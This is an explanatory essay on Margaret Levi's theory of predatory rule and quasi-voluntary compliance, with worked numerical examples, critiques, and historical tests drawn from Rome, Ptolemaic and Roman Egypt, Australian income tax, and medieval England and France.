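# Margaret Levi's Of Rule and Revenue: predatory rule and quasi-voluntary compliance

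## What is the theory of predatory rule?

*Of Rule and Revenue* (University of California Press, 1988) is a book by the American political scientist Margaret Levi about how states raise money and why their methods differ. States have taxed land, trade or income, and have used their own officials to collect the money or sold the job to private contractors. Levi's explanation, the theory of predatory rule, assumes that rulers want as much revenue as they can get. How much they get depends on how strong they are against the people they tax, what collection costs, and how much they care about revenue in later years. Levi applies the theory to republican Rome, medieval and Renaissance France and England, Britain's first income tax, and the income tax in Australia.

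Levi spent most of her career at the University of Washington before moving to Stanford. Stanford University's profile *Margaret Levi* lists five other books, including *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), and a term as president of the American Political Science Association. In 2019 she won the Johan Skytte Prize, a leading award in political science. In *Johan Skytte Prize Speech*, Levi (2019) said her aim in the 1988 book was to understand why revenue extraction varies over time and place. Her larger reason for studying revenue appears on the book's first page, quoted in Bräutigam's *Introduction*, where she equates the history of state revenue with "the history of the evolution of the state".

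The theory grew out of an argument among scholars in the 1970s about what a state is. Levi recalls in *Why We Need a New Theory of Government* that nearly all the important work came from sociologists and historians, most of it neo-Marxist, until her colleague Douglass North, an economist, published *Structure and Change in Economic History* in 1981. North's ruler resembles a monopolist who sells protection and justice in return for revenue and charges each group of subjects as much as it will pay. He is limited by rivals who might offer his subjects better terms and by the cost of running a tax system. Levi kept this ruler and both limits, broadened the threat from rivals to cover how much the ruler and others depend on each other, and added how much the ruler cares about the future.

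Levi developed an earlier version in an article, "The Predatory Theory of Rule", and the book's theory chapter has almost the same title. Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* cites the article from a 1983 collection, *The Microfoundations of Macrosociology*. The collection's title fits her method, which explains large things such as states by the choices of the people in them. *Of Rule and Revenue* nevertheless remains close to Marxism. Yücedoğru and Akçaoğlu's Turkish review of the book, *Hükmetmek ve Gelir Üzerine* (2022), reports her claim that the model is consistent with at least some versions of Marxist theory.

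### Who the ruler is, and what makes him predatory

The ruler is the person or group at the head of a state who decides its revenue policy, such as a king, a senate or an elected government. *Interrogations #3 with EOW comments* (Benson and fellow students, 2002), a set of graduate seminar memos from the University of Wisconsin with comments by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, quotes Levi's own wording on this. One of the students, Teresa Melgar, notes that Levi's rulers are sometimes principals, who control the state and take the benefit, and sometimes agents of powerful constituents. Levi treats both as revenue maximizers, but concedes on page 39 that the analysis becomes "considerably more difficult" in modern polities, or wherever the ruler is several people.

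Levi calls rulers predatory "in the sense that they are revenue maximizers" (p. 3), which is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning. As Yücedoğru and Akçaoğlu explain, all of her rulers are predatory, but not all of them exploit people. A ruler's power over property rights lets him exploit people directly, protect others who do, or prevent exploitation. He may want money for his own comfort, for more power, or for a social or ideological cause. Levi's theory applies whichever he wants, because all of these require money.

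Bradly Brewster, another of the Wisconsin students, thought the word "predatory" was a mistake. Levi says on page 7 that she does not assume taxation is theft, but then picks a term that implies it. Wright agreed that the language was loose, and suggested that her rulers want to be predatory but cannot always manage it. The complaint is fair, but it concerns only vocabulary. The theory's predictions would all be the same if Levi had written "revenue-maximizing" throughout.

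The ruler can also be a large group. *A predatory democracy?* (1994) applies the theory to classical Athens, where poor citizens were the majority and politicians needed their support. The study traces predatory rule to the implicit bargaining between these citizens and the politicians. Together they were the "ruler", and they faced constraints as a king would. The Athenians chose and organized their taxes in ways that saved on transaction costs. The bargaining power of the rich and their conditional willingness to pay (Levi's "quasi-voluntary compliance") help to explain why the taxation of wealth changed. Athens also had a way to find out who was rich without assessing anybody. A man ordered to pay for a warship could name someone he thought richer, who then had to take over the duty, swap estates with him, or let a court decide between them.

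### What holds the ruler back

Levi's three constraints are relative bargaining power, transaction costs and the discount rate. Yücedoğru and Akçaoğlu write that, in her account, these depend on the structure of the economy, international politics and the form of government.

Relative bargaining power is how much a ruler controls the resources other people need, compared with how much they control the resources he needs. A merchant who can ship his wealth abroad has more bargaining power than a farmer who cannot move his field, so a shift from farming to trade tends to weaken the ruler. War can strengthen or weaken him. A king who needs an army quickly has to accept the terms of whoever can pay for it, but subjects who fear invasion also need the king. An assembly strengthens taxpayers because it lets them refuse taxes together. The theory implies that a ruler will impose heavier taxes and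 make fewer concessions as his bargaining power rises. When it falls, he has to offer exemptions, services or a say in policy, and the best terms should go to the groups whose resources he needs most.

A ruler's past conduct also affects how easily he can get money later. Philip the Fair, king of France from 1285 to 1314, once demanded money from his barons for a war, did not fight it, and kept the money. Levi says he had a very hard time with later requests and had to offer more and make his promises credible.

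Transaction costs are the costs of negotiating a revenue policy, measuring what people owe, monitoring them and forcing them to pay. These costs differ greatly from one tax to another. Customs officers can count barrels in a harbour, while a tax on harvests requires visiting thousands of scattered farms, and a tax on income requires either written accounts or honest taxpayers. Economic change therefore alters which taxes are worth collecting. For example, a state mostly cannot tax income until its people work for wages and keep books instead of eating what they grow. The theory implies that if the cost of collecting a tax rises, the ruler will switch to something easier to measure, hand collection to contractors, or settle for less revenue, and that if the cost falls, he will tax what he previously left alone.

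Some of these costs come from resistance. Levi says that tax collectors feared for their lives in the Roman Empire's colonized areas and in French villages that did not fully accept the monarch's right to demand money. She began her research expecting efficiency and transaction costs to be the main drivers of policy, but became convinced that "political transaction costs" were far more important than economic ones. By these she means the bargaining power of the people who have to pay and the process of winning their acquiescence. The phrase is a little awkward because it counts bargaining power as a transaction cost, while the theory treats the two as separate constraints. Separating them helps in analyzing a parliament, which gives taxpayers more power against the ruler but also makes bargaining with them easier, because he can deal with one body instead of a thousand landowners. The taxpayers'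 added power should lower revenue and the easier bargaining should raise it, and the theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

A ruler's discount rate is how much less he values future revenue than revenue now. A king who expects his son to inherit has more reason to care about the tax base in thirty years than a general who took power last month and expects another general to replace him next month.

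A small calculation makes this exact. The numbers are illustrative and not Levi's. Suppose a ruler can choose between two policies. Policy A squeezes hard and brings in 150 this year, but merchants leave and farmers sell their oxen, so it yields only 60 in every year after that. Policy B brings in 100 every year. Let *d*, the discount factor, be what one unit of next year's revenue is worth to the ruler today. A high discount rate means a low *d*. Revenue two years away is worth *d*² per unit, and so on, which gives these totals:

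A = 150 + 60*d* + 60*d*² + … = 150 + 60*d*/(1 − *d*)

B = 100 + 100*d* + 100*d*² + … = 100/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both values by (1 − *d*) shows that A is worth more than B when 150 − 90*d* is greater than 100, or when *d* is below 5/9 (about 0.56). A ruler with a *d* of 0.9 values A at 690 and B at 1,000, and so leaves the merchants alone. If *d* is 0.4, A is worth 190 and B about 167, so the ruler squeezes the merchants.

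Fear of overthrow lowers a ruler's *d*. If he faces the same chance *p* of losing power each year, gets nothing after losing it, and is otherwise perfectly patient, his *d* is 1 − *p*. He switches to policy A when the yearly risk of overthrow passes 4/9, or about 44%. A ruler facing that much risk is desperate, but the threshold is lower if policy A does less damage to later revenue. If it left 90 a year afterwards instead of 60, a yearly risk of about 17% would be enough. The theory thus implies that insecure rulers, even if they are no greedier than secure ones, will sell offices, borrow against future taxes and seize what they can, while secure rulers will pay for land surveys and trained officials, which cost money now and bring it back slowly.

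### Do rulers really maximize revenue?

On page 4, Levi acknowledges the objection that some rulers have wanted to reduce revenue or cared more about some particular social end. Her examples include the "few pious kings of history", nineteenth-century liberals and twentieth-century monetarists. She replies that such rulers are exceptional.

César Rodríguez, whose memo Wright called a "superb critique", objects that tax cuts recur too regularly, in the United States and elsewhere, to count as rare exceptions. He also rejects a better defence that he offers on Levi's behalf, that rulers who cut taxes would still like more revenue but face tighter constraints. On this reading, George W. Bush cut taxes because powerful lobbies had paid for his campaign. Rodríguez argues instead that Bush and Margaret Thatcher promised lower taxes as a way to win power and keep it, not because capitalists had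 weakened them. Any ruler's first aim is to stay in power. Revenue often helps with that, since armies and election promises both cost money, but a ruler who depends on a group that prefers to keep its money may survive best by collecting less. Wright adds that some rulers belong to the elite they serve and want to maximize that elite's income, which may have little to do with the treasury's.

Economists have reached similar conclusions using other models. In *When is a State Predatory?*, Robinson (1999) models a government that decides how much to invest in public goods. The investment makes society richer, but it also makes people outside the ruling group better able to contest power, so the government may hold back. Robinson calls this failure to promote development "predatory", which is not Levi's sense of the word. The problem is worst where holding power brings large benefits and natural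 resources are plentiful. The model complicates the discounting argument above, because a ruler who values the future highly may still underinvest if development threatens his future hold on power.

*The Paradox of Power* (Ma and Rubin, 2017) examines the hardest historical case for the theory, Qing China. The Qing emperors had stronger rights over people and property than any European monarch, so by Levi's first constraint they should have taxed heavily, but they taxed lightly compared with the leading powers of Western Europe. Official spending averaged about 36 million taels of silver a year between 1662 and 1849, with almost no trend, although the empire's population and territory were growing.

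Ma and Rubin's explanation focuses on the officials who collected the taxes. The emperor could not simply order high taxes and pay his officials well for collecting them, because they knew that no law stopped him from confiscating their wealth in the next crisis. He therefore paid them little, demanded little revenue, and let them take extra, unrecorded taxes from the peasantry. This arrangement worked only while he could not see how much they had taken. In Ma and Rubin's model, an absolutist ruler can be better off without good records, because a weak administration protects officials from confiscation when he cannot credibly promise to leave their wealth alone. They add that such rulers also often weaken their own agents on purpose, for fear that the agents will become rivals.

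The Qing case counts at least partly against Levi's theory, although Ma and Rubin direct their criticism of "simple revenue maximizers" at Mancur Olson. A defender of Levi could attribute the whole case to transaction costs, since the emperor wanted more revenue and his officials made it too difficult to collect. But Levi's theory assumes that a ruler would loosen the constraints on him if he could, and the emperor gained from keeping one of them in place. Someone using the theory would have predicted the opposite of what a secure and powerful emperor did about his tax records.

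That defence also shows how the theory could become empty. Matt Dimick, another of the students, called it tautological because we can always say afterwards that a person preferred what he did. He also doubted that rulers are motivated to maximize revenue, since a modern politician's own income does not rise and fall with the treasury's. Wright replied that "revenue" is probably shorthand for the means to accomplish things, whatever those things are. This answers the doubt about motive, but if rulers maximize power in general, then a tax cut that wins an election also counts as maximizing, and the theory no longer explains anything about taxes.

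If every tax cut counts as proof that some constraint tightened, no tax cut can refute the theory. It becomes refutable if researchers measure the constraints independently of the taxes. It would then count heavily against Levi's theory if a ruler defeated his rivals, found a cheaper way to assess incomes and faced no threat to his position, but cut taxes in a way that permanently lowered revenue. So would a pair of states whose rulers had similar bargaining power, collection costs and security but pursued very different tax policies. Robyn Autry thought such pairs were easy to imagine, and suggested that cultural ideas about which policies are appropriate would explain the difference.

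The constraints on some rulers are easier to measure before looking at their policies than the constraints on others. For a medieval king, a researcher can count the armed barons, the royal officials and the recent depositions. Constraints on an elected government are much harder to measure, because the best evidence that voters have bargaining power over taxes is often the tax cut itself. The rival view, that rulers put survival first, has the same weakness, since almost anything a politician does can be interpreted as an attempt to stay in office. Its one advantage is that it predicts rulers will give up revenue when revenue and survival conflict, as they did in Qing China.

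## Why do people pay taxes they could evade?

Forcing people to pay taxes is expensive, so a ruler who wants as much revenue as possible does better if most people pay without being forced. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance. People choose to pay, although the state could punish them for refusing, and they keep paying as long as the ruler keeps his side of the bargain and other people pay too. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, applies the term to people who are legally obliged to pay but do so because they have confidence in the government and feel that they ought to.

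A shopkeeper who declares his full takings only because he expects an audit will stop when the audits stop. One who considers tax a duty will carry on even if his neighbours cheat and the minister steals the money. A quasi-voluntary payer declares his takings without an inspector present, but he will reconsider if he learns that his neighbours are cheating or the minister is stealing. In a normal year all three file the same return, so an observer can tell them apart only when conditions change.

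Many people also have several motives at once, which is one reason Feldman (2025), in *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, defines voluntary compliance simply as compliance without state coercion. Levi's quasi-voluntary compliance differs because the threat of coercion remains in the background and, in her account, helps make people willing to comply.

Levi (2022), in *Trustworthy Government*, lists the ruler's side of the bargain as goods and services, fair ways of making and carrying out policy, and the administrative capacity to do the job, which includes finding and punishing free-riders (people who take the benefits without contributing). Scholz (2003), in *Contractual Compliance and the Federal Income Tax System*, which extends Levi's idea, uses the example of a village that needs protection from bandits to explain why a government owes its taxpayers this punishment of free-riders.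 Every villager is better off if all help with the defence, but each would do better still by staying at home while the others fight. In a small village, the neighbours can see who stayed at home and refuse to trade with him. In a country of millions, honest taxpayers cannot watch each other, so they need the state to do it for them.

Punishing an evader therefore deters would-be evaders and reassures honest people that they are not paying on behalf of cheats. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, argues that a tax authority with a reputation for legitimacy can usually win compliance without using its harshest powers, while taxpayers remain aware that it has them. But those powers also threaten the people who pay. Scholz concludes that taxpayers need credible limits on the state's use of force as well as protection from free-riders. He adds that conditional payment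 gives citizens influence over the government outside elections, and asks readers to compare what would happen if 10% of voters stayed at home with what would happen if they stopped paying tax.

### The price of consent

An example with invented numbers (not Levi's) shows how much a ruler should be willing to spend to win consent. Suppose 100 people each owe a tax of 1. Ten of them always pay. Sixty pay if they trust the ruler and see that at least 75 people, including themselves, are paying. The other 30 pay only if he forces them, which costs him *k* per person, where *k* is less than 1. To earn trust, he has to spend *G* on services and fair treatment.

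If the ruler spends *G* but enforces nothing, at most 70 people are willing to pay. That is fewer than 75, so the 60 conditional payers drop out and only ten people pay. If he forces just five of the 30, the count reaches 75 and the conditional payers stay in. With *k* at 0.5, forcing those five costs him 2.5 and brings in 65 more in tax. Each further person he forces brings in 1 and costs less than 1, so he forces all 30, and everyone pays.

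He could also save *G*, give up on trust, and force everyone except the ten who always pay. His net revenue under the two policies is:

Rule by consent = 100 − 30*k* − *G*

Rule by force = 100 − 90*k*

Consent brings in more when *G* is less than 60*k*. With *k* at 0.5, the ruler will spend up to 30 on services and fair treatment. That limit is what it would cost him to coerce the 60, so anything that makes enforcement cheaper, as AI might, reduces what he is willing to offer them.

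The example also shows why lost consent is hard to win back. Suppose the 60 have already stopped paying. Forcing the 30 now produces only 40 payers, too few to bring anyone back. The ruler must also force 35 of the conditional payers before the count reaches 75 and the remaining 25 return on their own. He can then stop forcing the 35, but he has spent 35*k* to restore compliance that he could have maintained for less. Real taxpayers cannot count how many others pay. They guess from gossip, newspapers and scandals, so a few notorious evaders may do more damage than the loss of their own taxes.

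### The Australian income tax

Levi's book has a chapter on compliance with Australia's federal income tax. The federal government first levied the tax in 1915 to help pay for the First World War, and the Second World War made it far more important. According to Tilley (2020), federal and state taxes together rose from about 12% of GDP before the Second World War to about 25% during it, then averaged around 20% through the 1950s and 1960s, and income tax became the dominant source of revenue.

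The Australian Taxation Office's own history, *Chapter eight* (2010), describes "almost automatic compliance" and little public interest in the office's work from the 1950s until the avoidance schemes of the 1970s. The staff could not have checked returns closely. By the figures in the ATO's *Chapter seven* (2010), the office had 10,877 tax officers in 1970 for about 6.5 million income tax returns a year, or roughly 600 returns per officer. In 1971–72 investigators completed 5,672 investigations, fewer than one per thousand returns.

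Those numbers fit Levi's account, but they do not prove that people paid willingly. Employers withheld tax from wages, which left most workers little chance to evade, so willingness mattered most among companies, investors and the self-employed. People also still feared tax investigators. One former investigator recalled that even the accountants were very afraid when his team drove into a country town. Some people were already evading tax. In the early 1970s a plumber working at the Canberra house of Edward Cain, the Commissioner of Taxation, asked for cash because it "keeps the tax man off my back", but Cain wrote him a cheque.

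The office's main legal tool against avoidance was section 260 of the Income Tax Assessment Act, which voided contracts that people made to avoid tax. Read literally, it would have covered almost any business decision, so judges had always interpreted it narrowly. Xynas (2011), in *Tax Planning, Avoidance and Evasion in Australia 1970-2010*, traces how far the High Court narrowed it under Chief Justice Garfield Barwick. In *Mullens* (1976), the court held that section 260 did not apply to a taxpayer who chose the most favourable of the options that the Act offered. *Cridland* (1977) was a test case for about 5,000 university students who had become beneficiaries of a trust so that they could class themselves as primary producers. This let them average their incomes over several years for tax purposes, as farmers could. The court accepted that only the tax advantage could explain what the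 students had done, but still ruled for the student.

Lawyers and accountants sold such schemes openly. The most notorious was known as the "bottom of the harbour" scheme. Xynas quotes an example from the criminologist Peter Grabosky. A company with a profit of $100,000 owed $46,000 in tax, which would have left its owner $54,000. Instead of paying, he sold the company to a promoter for $90,000. The promoter took out the company's money, kept $10,000 as commission, and passed the empty company to someone with few assets and no interest in keeping its records. When the tax fell due, the tax office had nobody to collect it from.

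Estimates of the lost revenue vary widely. In *Thinking about Tax Avoidance*, Potas cites tax office figures showing that the bottom-of-the-harbour schemes involved 6,688 companies and between $500 million and $1 billion in evaded tax. For avoidance schemes of every kind, he reports estimates from the early 1980s ranging from $3 billion to more than $10 billion a year. Ten billion dollars would be about 40% of the $24.68 billion the tax office collected in 1980–81.

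The government was slow to respond. The Treasurer proposed laws against some early schemes in 1974, but the weakening Labor government never enacted them. From December 1977 a new Treasurer, John Howard, began announcing bans that took effect on the day he announced them, with legislation to follow. Parliament made many of the company-stripping schemes a crime in 1980. In 1981 it replaced section 260 with Part IVA, which lets the Commissioner set aside a scheme whose sole or dominant purpose is a tax benefit. The tax office hired 400 more staff in 1979–80 and 180 more in early 1983, and in 1983–84 its compliance work brought in $292.8 million in revenue and penalties. By July 1984 special prosecutors had charged 28 people with tax fraud. The Act, originally 81 pages long, had reached 1,475 pages by the start of 1985–86.

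A 1982 law went further and recovered tax that companies had escaped through bottom-of-the-harbour schemes as far back as 1972. Senator Don Chipp objected that ordinary citizens need to know what the law is when they act. Xynas writes that the opposition softened because most taxpayers were angry at the people who had used the schemes. The government also taxed capital gains and fringe benefits for the first time, closing gaps that had mostly benefited people with high incomes.

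In 1986 the office stopped checking every return and moved to self-assessment, which relied more on taxpayers' own figures. Assessors had been giving 9 million returns little more than a glance, and an internal review had found that this did little to deter evasion. The office moved its assessors to other technical work.

Levi treats the episode as a case of unfairness. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, cite her book for the point that workers whose tax came out of their pay protested a system that let the well-off evade easily. In terms of her two conditions, the workers could see that others were not paying and that the government was failing to make them pay.

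The tax office's history offers other explanations. Income tax brackets had hardly changed since the early 1950s, so inflation pushed many people into higher ones. Xynas reports that between 1955 and 1971 prices rose by about 55%, wages by 117% and income tax collections by 332%, though some of the rise in collections came from population growth. Promoters used tax incentives for investment to design new schemes, computers made money easier to hide, and limits on staff numbers forced the office to cut back on investigations. The history also mentions a changing sense of morality among taxpayers. Formal objections to tax assessments more than doubled, from 8,182 in 1970 to 18,633 in 1974, before the best-known court rulings, so those rulings cannot have started the trouble.

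Any of these pressures could have increased avoidance among people who had never cared whether others paid. The buyers of the schemes are weak evidence for Levi, because they had high tax bills and advisers with an apparently legal way to cut them. People who did not buy schemes are better evidence, because they protested and tolerated a retrospective law that they might otherwise have opposed. But their protests don't show that they evaded tax themselves. To show that willingness to pay had collapsed, a researcher would need to find that ordinary taxpayers padded their deductions or took cash jobs more often after the schemes became public. The nearest figure comes from 1978–79, when auditors found errors in 7,279 of 10,333 cases. Those audits had only just started nationwide, so there was no earlier error rate to compare with, and the auditors may have picked suspicious returns.

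### Evidence from surveys and experiments

Levi, Sacks and Tyler tested the theory on a much larger scale with the Afrobarometer, a survey of public opinion in Africa. They used face-to-face interviews from 2005 with more than 23,000 people in 17 countries. Interviewers asked respondents whether they agreed that the tax department always has the right to make people pay taxes. The researchers estimated how the answers varied with people's views of their government, holding age, health, possessions and other characteristics constant.

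The average respondent had a 74% chance of agreeing. Administrative competence made the largest difference. People who thought that tax officials were honest and that the state would act against evaders, including top officials, were 16 percentage points more likely to agree than those who thought the opposite. Believing that the government treated citizens and one's own ethnic group fairly added 11 points. Never having gone without food in the past year, the measure used for government performance, added only 2.9 points. National income and political rights made no significant difference.

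This ranking fits Levi's theory, in which enforcement against others is central. But the survey did not measure whether respondents paid their taxes, or even whether they were willing to. A person can agree that the tax department has a right to collect and still hide his income. The competence questions also mix two motives that must be separated to test the theory, because someone who expects the state to pursue evaders may be reassured that his neighbours will pay or afraid of being caught himself. The data also come from a single point in time, so they cannot show that a government will gain acceptance if it becomes fairer or more competent.

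The same article describes a case in Nairobi that comes closer to conditional payment. Residents of Karen-Langata, a wealthy suburb, sued the city council because it would not show them how it spent their annual charges while rubbish piled up and sewage pipes burst. They wanted proof that the council was providing services in return. The High Court ordered the council to set up a joint fund with the suburb and collect charges there only through that fund.

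More recent work supports part of the theory. *Trust and state effectiveness* (2024) models citizens who comply more readily when they are convinced a policy is good, which makes the policy cheaper to carry out and may make new policies possible. The Integrated Values Survey and data on voluntary compliance in Britain during COVID-19 both fit the model's prediction that compliance rises with trust in government. This is the mechanism behind *G* in the example above, although following pandemic advice differs from paying taxes.

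Randomized experiments on real taxpayers are less encouraging. Feldman reports field experiments by the criminologist Barak Ariel in which taxpayers received letters with either a moral appeal or a threat of penalties. Neither letter significantly improved tax reporting. This suggests that it is hard to stir conscience or fear by letter. It is weaker evidence against Levi's theory, because a moral appeal gives people no new reason to think that the government keeps its promises or that their neighbours pay. A fairer test would give some taxpayers reliable evidence about one of these things and then compare their payments with everyone else's.

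Feldman also reviews research suggesting that people respond more to the chance of detection than to the size of the penalty. Levi's theory gives another reason to prefer frequent checks with mild fines, because they show honest taxpayers that the state is watching everyone.

### Contingent consent and the 2019 revision

Levi extended the idea from taxes to military service in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism*. Under what she calls "contingent consent", people volunteer for a sacrifice their government asks of them if they think the government and their fellow citizens will act fairly. Volunteering for a war is in some ways a better test than paying tax, because the sacrifice is enormous and researchers can observe who enlists. Levi prefers such evidence to surveys about trust, which often measure how much people like the politicians in office.

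English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers for both world wars, but very few French-speaking Canadians did. Levi's explanation is that French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education and respect for their language. They also had good reason to fear that they would receive orders in English, which not all of them understood. Both are complaints about an untrustworthy government, but many French speakers also had an objection that better schools would not have answered. They believed that the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada itself was invaded, so the government had no right to conscript them.

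In 2019 Levi acknowledged that she had not always paid enough attention to such arguments about a government's right to rule. She now distinguishes a trustworthy government, which keeps its promises, acts fairly and delivers, from a legitimate one, which must also have a justification for its power that people accept. People who consider the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate comply only under coercion. Those who consider it trustworthy comply if they believe it will make free-riders comply too. Those who consider it both trustworthy and legitimate comply without coercion or assurance that others will comply.

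This narrows the 1988 account, in which quasi-voluntary compliance required both that the ruler keep the bargain and that others pay. Now the behaviour of others matters only to people who trust the government without fully accepting its right to rule. In the example of the 100 taxpayers, suppose 20 of the 60 conditional payers come to see the ruler as legitimate. If enforcement then breaks down, 30 people keep paying instead of 10. If all 60 come to see him as legitimate, 70 people pay without enforcement. A revenue-maximizing ruler therefore has reason to spend money on persuading people of his right to rule, as well as on services and inspectors.

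Levi admits that the revision is hard to test, because people with any of these attitudes may pay and researchers can hardly change a government's legitimacy to see what happens. The revision also leaves out people who accept a ruler's right to govern but do not trust him to provide goods and services. Levi treats trustworthiness as necessary for legitimacy, which would rule this combination out, yet she allows in a note to the same chapter that monarchies and theocracies may have claims to legitimacy even when they are far from trustworthy in providing these things. A peasant who believed that God had chosen the king, and expected nothing from the king in return, might have paid for reasons that neither version of the theory describes.

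## Do Rome, France, England and Britain bear the theory out?

Later research on Rome, on France and England, and on Britain's first income tax makes it possible to check which of Levi's constraints shaped how rulers taxed.

### Tax farming in Rome

The Roman Republic sold the right to collect many of its provincial taxes, a practice called tax farming. Usually every five years, Rome auctioned the taxes of a province to companies of private investors, the *publicani*. The highest bidder paid the state in advance and then sent its own people to collect. The company kept whatever they collected above the bid and absorbed any shortfall. This gave Rome predictable revenue without the need for a tax office in the province.

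This convenient arrangement harmed the people of the province. Rome had no census there to show what anyone owed, and the only official who could restrain the company was the governor, an elected magistrate with a short term and no salary. *Tax collection in the Roman Empire* (Gutiérrez and Martínez-Esteller, 2021) compares his position to a franchise in which he supplied order and revenue and, in practice, lived off the province. Many governors colluded with the tax farmers they were supposed to supervise.

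Levi explains the growth of tax farming by transaction costs. As Rome expanded into larger and less familiar territory, it became harder to measure what people owed and to check that they paid, so the state left tax collection to contractors. But on page 93 she concedes that the contractors may have raised these costs as much as they lowered them. She also concedes that the early emperors still had a vast territory and a small staff when the tax farmers were losing influence. Since these conditions had not changed, they cannot explain why the policy did.

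Monson (2007), in *Rule and Revenue in Egypt and Rome*, finds this part of her account less convincing, and adds that the early Roman evidence makes it hard to judge. He suggests instead that Rome's leading families had political reasons to prefer rotating offices. A term in the provinces paid for their election campaigns, and a rival might have taken control of a permanent tax bureaucracy.

Levi explains the decline of tax farming by rulers' discount rates, and the history of the province of Asia, in what is now western Turkey, fits her explanation well. In 48 BC Julius Caesar, who had just defeated his main opponents, replaced the tax farmers there with officials for the direct taxes and reportedly cut the burden by a third. After his assassination in 44 BC, Brutus and Cassius supposedly took ten years of taxes from Asia in a single year. Mark Antony then took another nine years' worth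 to fight Octavian. None of these men could expect to benefit from Asia's prosperity in ten years' time if he lost the war. Octavian won and became the emperor Augustus, so he could expect to benefit from it. He and his successors took most direct taxes away from the tax farmers, who still collected some other taxes. *Publicani in the Principate* (McLeister 2016) follows their work well into the imperial period.

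The theory is less clear about how heavily Augustus should have taxed. Victory gave him reason to tax lightly to protect the tax base, but it also let him tax heavily because no one was left who could resist him. Monson treats the prediction of heavier taxes as a rival to Levi's, but it also follows from her first constraint, relative bargaining power. His Egyptian evidence therefore shows which of her constraints was stronger.

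### Monson's test in Egypt

Egypt is a good place to look because many of its tax records survive on papyrus and broken pottery. Until 30 BC it was an independent kingdom under the Ptolemies, a dynasty founded by one of Alexander the Great's generals. In the last two centuries of their rule they faced a major revolt or civil war at least once a generation, and from 205 to 185 BC they lost control of the whole south. After Rome annexed Egypt, the countryside was mostly quiet until the middle of the second century AD.

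Under the Ptolemies, the owner of ordinary farmland in the Nile Valley paid a harvest tax. Each year a scribe set the amount based on the quality of the land and the height of the flood. It was usually between four and eight artabas of wheat per aroura (an artaba was about 39 litres, and an aroura a little over a quarter of a hectare). A survey of the region around Edfu gives an average of 6.34 artabas per aroura. Historians put a normal harvest at about ten, so these owners handed over more than half their crop. Farmers had little reason to improve their land, because they could expect the scribe to raise their tax if they did.

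The Romans charged a flat tax on private land, usually one artaba. A survey from AD 47 shows that 78% of the land in one southern village was subject to this tax or a variant. The other 22% was public land, where farmers still paid high and variable rents. Land also became far more valuable. Around 100 BC, an aroura near the town of Pathyris sold for an average of 31 silver drachmas, compared with 316 in Roman Egypt. The Ptolemaic prices are in bronze coins of uncertain value, but Monson finds that Roman prices were 5 to 15 times higher at every realistic conversion rate. His sample is small, and he cannot fully allow for differences in land quality.

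He concludes that secure rulers taxed more lightly, as Levi's argument about discount rates implies. The emperor Tiberius apparently reasoned the same way. When a governor of Egypt sent him more revenue than expected, Tiberius replied that he wanted his sheep "sheared, not flayed".

Two points fit the theory less well. Receipts for the old harvest tax continue until AD 14, the last year of Augustus's reign, so Egypt had been under Roman rule for more than forty years before the tax changed. Monson also shows that the tax burden fell, but not that the emperors gained revenue by lowering it. In Levi's theory, a patient ruler taxes lightly because the tax base will grow, but a flat tax of one artaba brings in the same amount however much wheat the field produces. The emperors could recover the lost revenue only by taxing newly cultivated land, collecting more from other taxes, or spending less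 on administration. Monson has good evidence that trade and towns grew, but no totals for revenue.

Savings on administration may have mattered a great deal. As Monson acknowledges, the harvest tax required officials to inspect the fields regularly and others to watch them, while a flat tax needed much less inspection and supervision. He also thinks the emperors may have feared any governor who controlled a tax bureaucracy fit for an Egyptian king.

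The sociologist Edgar Kiser offers a rival explanation for Rome as a whole, centred on the control of agents. In his work with Joshua Kane, as Gutiérrez and Martínez-Esteller summarize it, the performance of the tax system depended on the form of the state. The many members of the Senate had trouble agreeing on how to control their tax collectors, a problem that a single emperor did not have. In Gutiérrez and Martínez-Esteller's own, similar account, Augustus had censuses taken, chose many of the governors himself, and had the tax contractors supervised by salaried officials who had careers to protect. For some new taxes, the contractors now paid the state a percentage of what they collected instead of a fixed sum in advance.

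Better control of agents lowers transaction costs, so this explanation fits Levi's framework without relying on the discount rate. The two factors also work together, because only a fairly secure ruler has reason to pay for a census. Egypt helps to separate them. Officials under the Ptolemies normally had a single master, the king, yet they were abusive and taxes were heavy. Insecurity can explain this, but the number of masters cannot.

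The rival accounts also disagree about what happened to taxes. Gutiérrez and Martínez-Esteller write that collections rose under Augustus and that people in the provinces may have paid more in return for peace, while Monson finds a lighter burden. The state could have received more while taxpayers paid less if middlemen stopped keeping the difference. But the two claims about what taxpayers paid conflict, unless they apply to different provinces.

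### France and England

By the fourteenth century, English kings were obtaining war taxes from a single national parliament, while French kings had to negotiate theirs region by region. Levi attributes the difference to relative bargaining power. English monarchs were weaker against their subjects, she argues, and so had to make concessions that French monarchs could avoid. She calls it a "paradox" that the Parliament that grew out of this weakness increased the Crown's capacity to tax. In England, the ease of bargaining with a single body evidently raised revenue more than the taxpayers' added power reduced it.

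Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that the English Crown was never weaker than the French. All land in England was ultimately held from the king, which gave him power over his nobles that few other rulers had. From the eleventh century, a noble who did not appear at the king's court marked himself as a rebel. Towns and counties also had to send representatives, at their own expense, and the king required these men to have full powers to commit their communities, so nobody at home could refuse a tax on the ground that he had not agreed to it. Representation began as a duty that the king imposed, and people began competing for seats in Parliament only around 1400.

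Her figures are hard to reconcile with a weak Crown. She cites the historian Joseph Strayer's judgement that in the 1290s England could match France "man for man" and "pound for pound", with less than a fifth of France's population and much less than a quarter of its wealth. The English therefore raised more than five times as much per head. Boucoyannis, in *Medieval Institutions*, adds that English kings were extracting two to three times as much as French kings before Parliament emerged, and that they taxed their nobles, which most rulers on the Continent could not do. From the biographies of 317 English nobles, she calculates that the Crown had confiscated land from at least 44% of them. This last figure measures royal strength without using revenue, which avoids the circularity of treating high revenue as the only sign of a strong king and then claiming that strong kings raise more.

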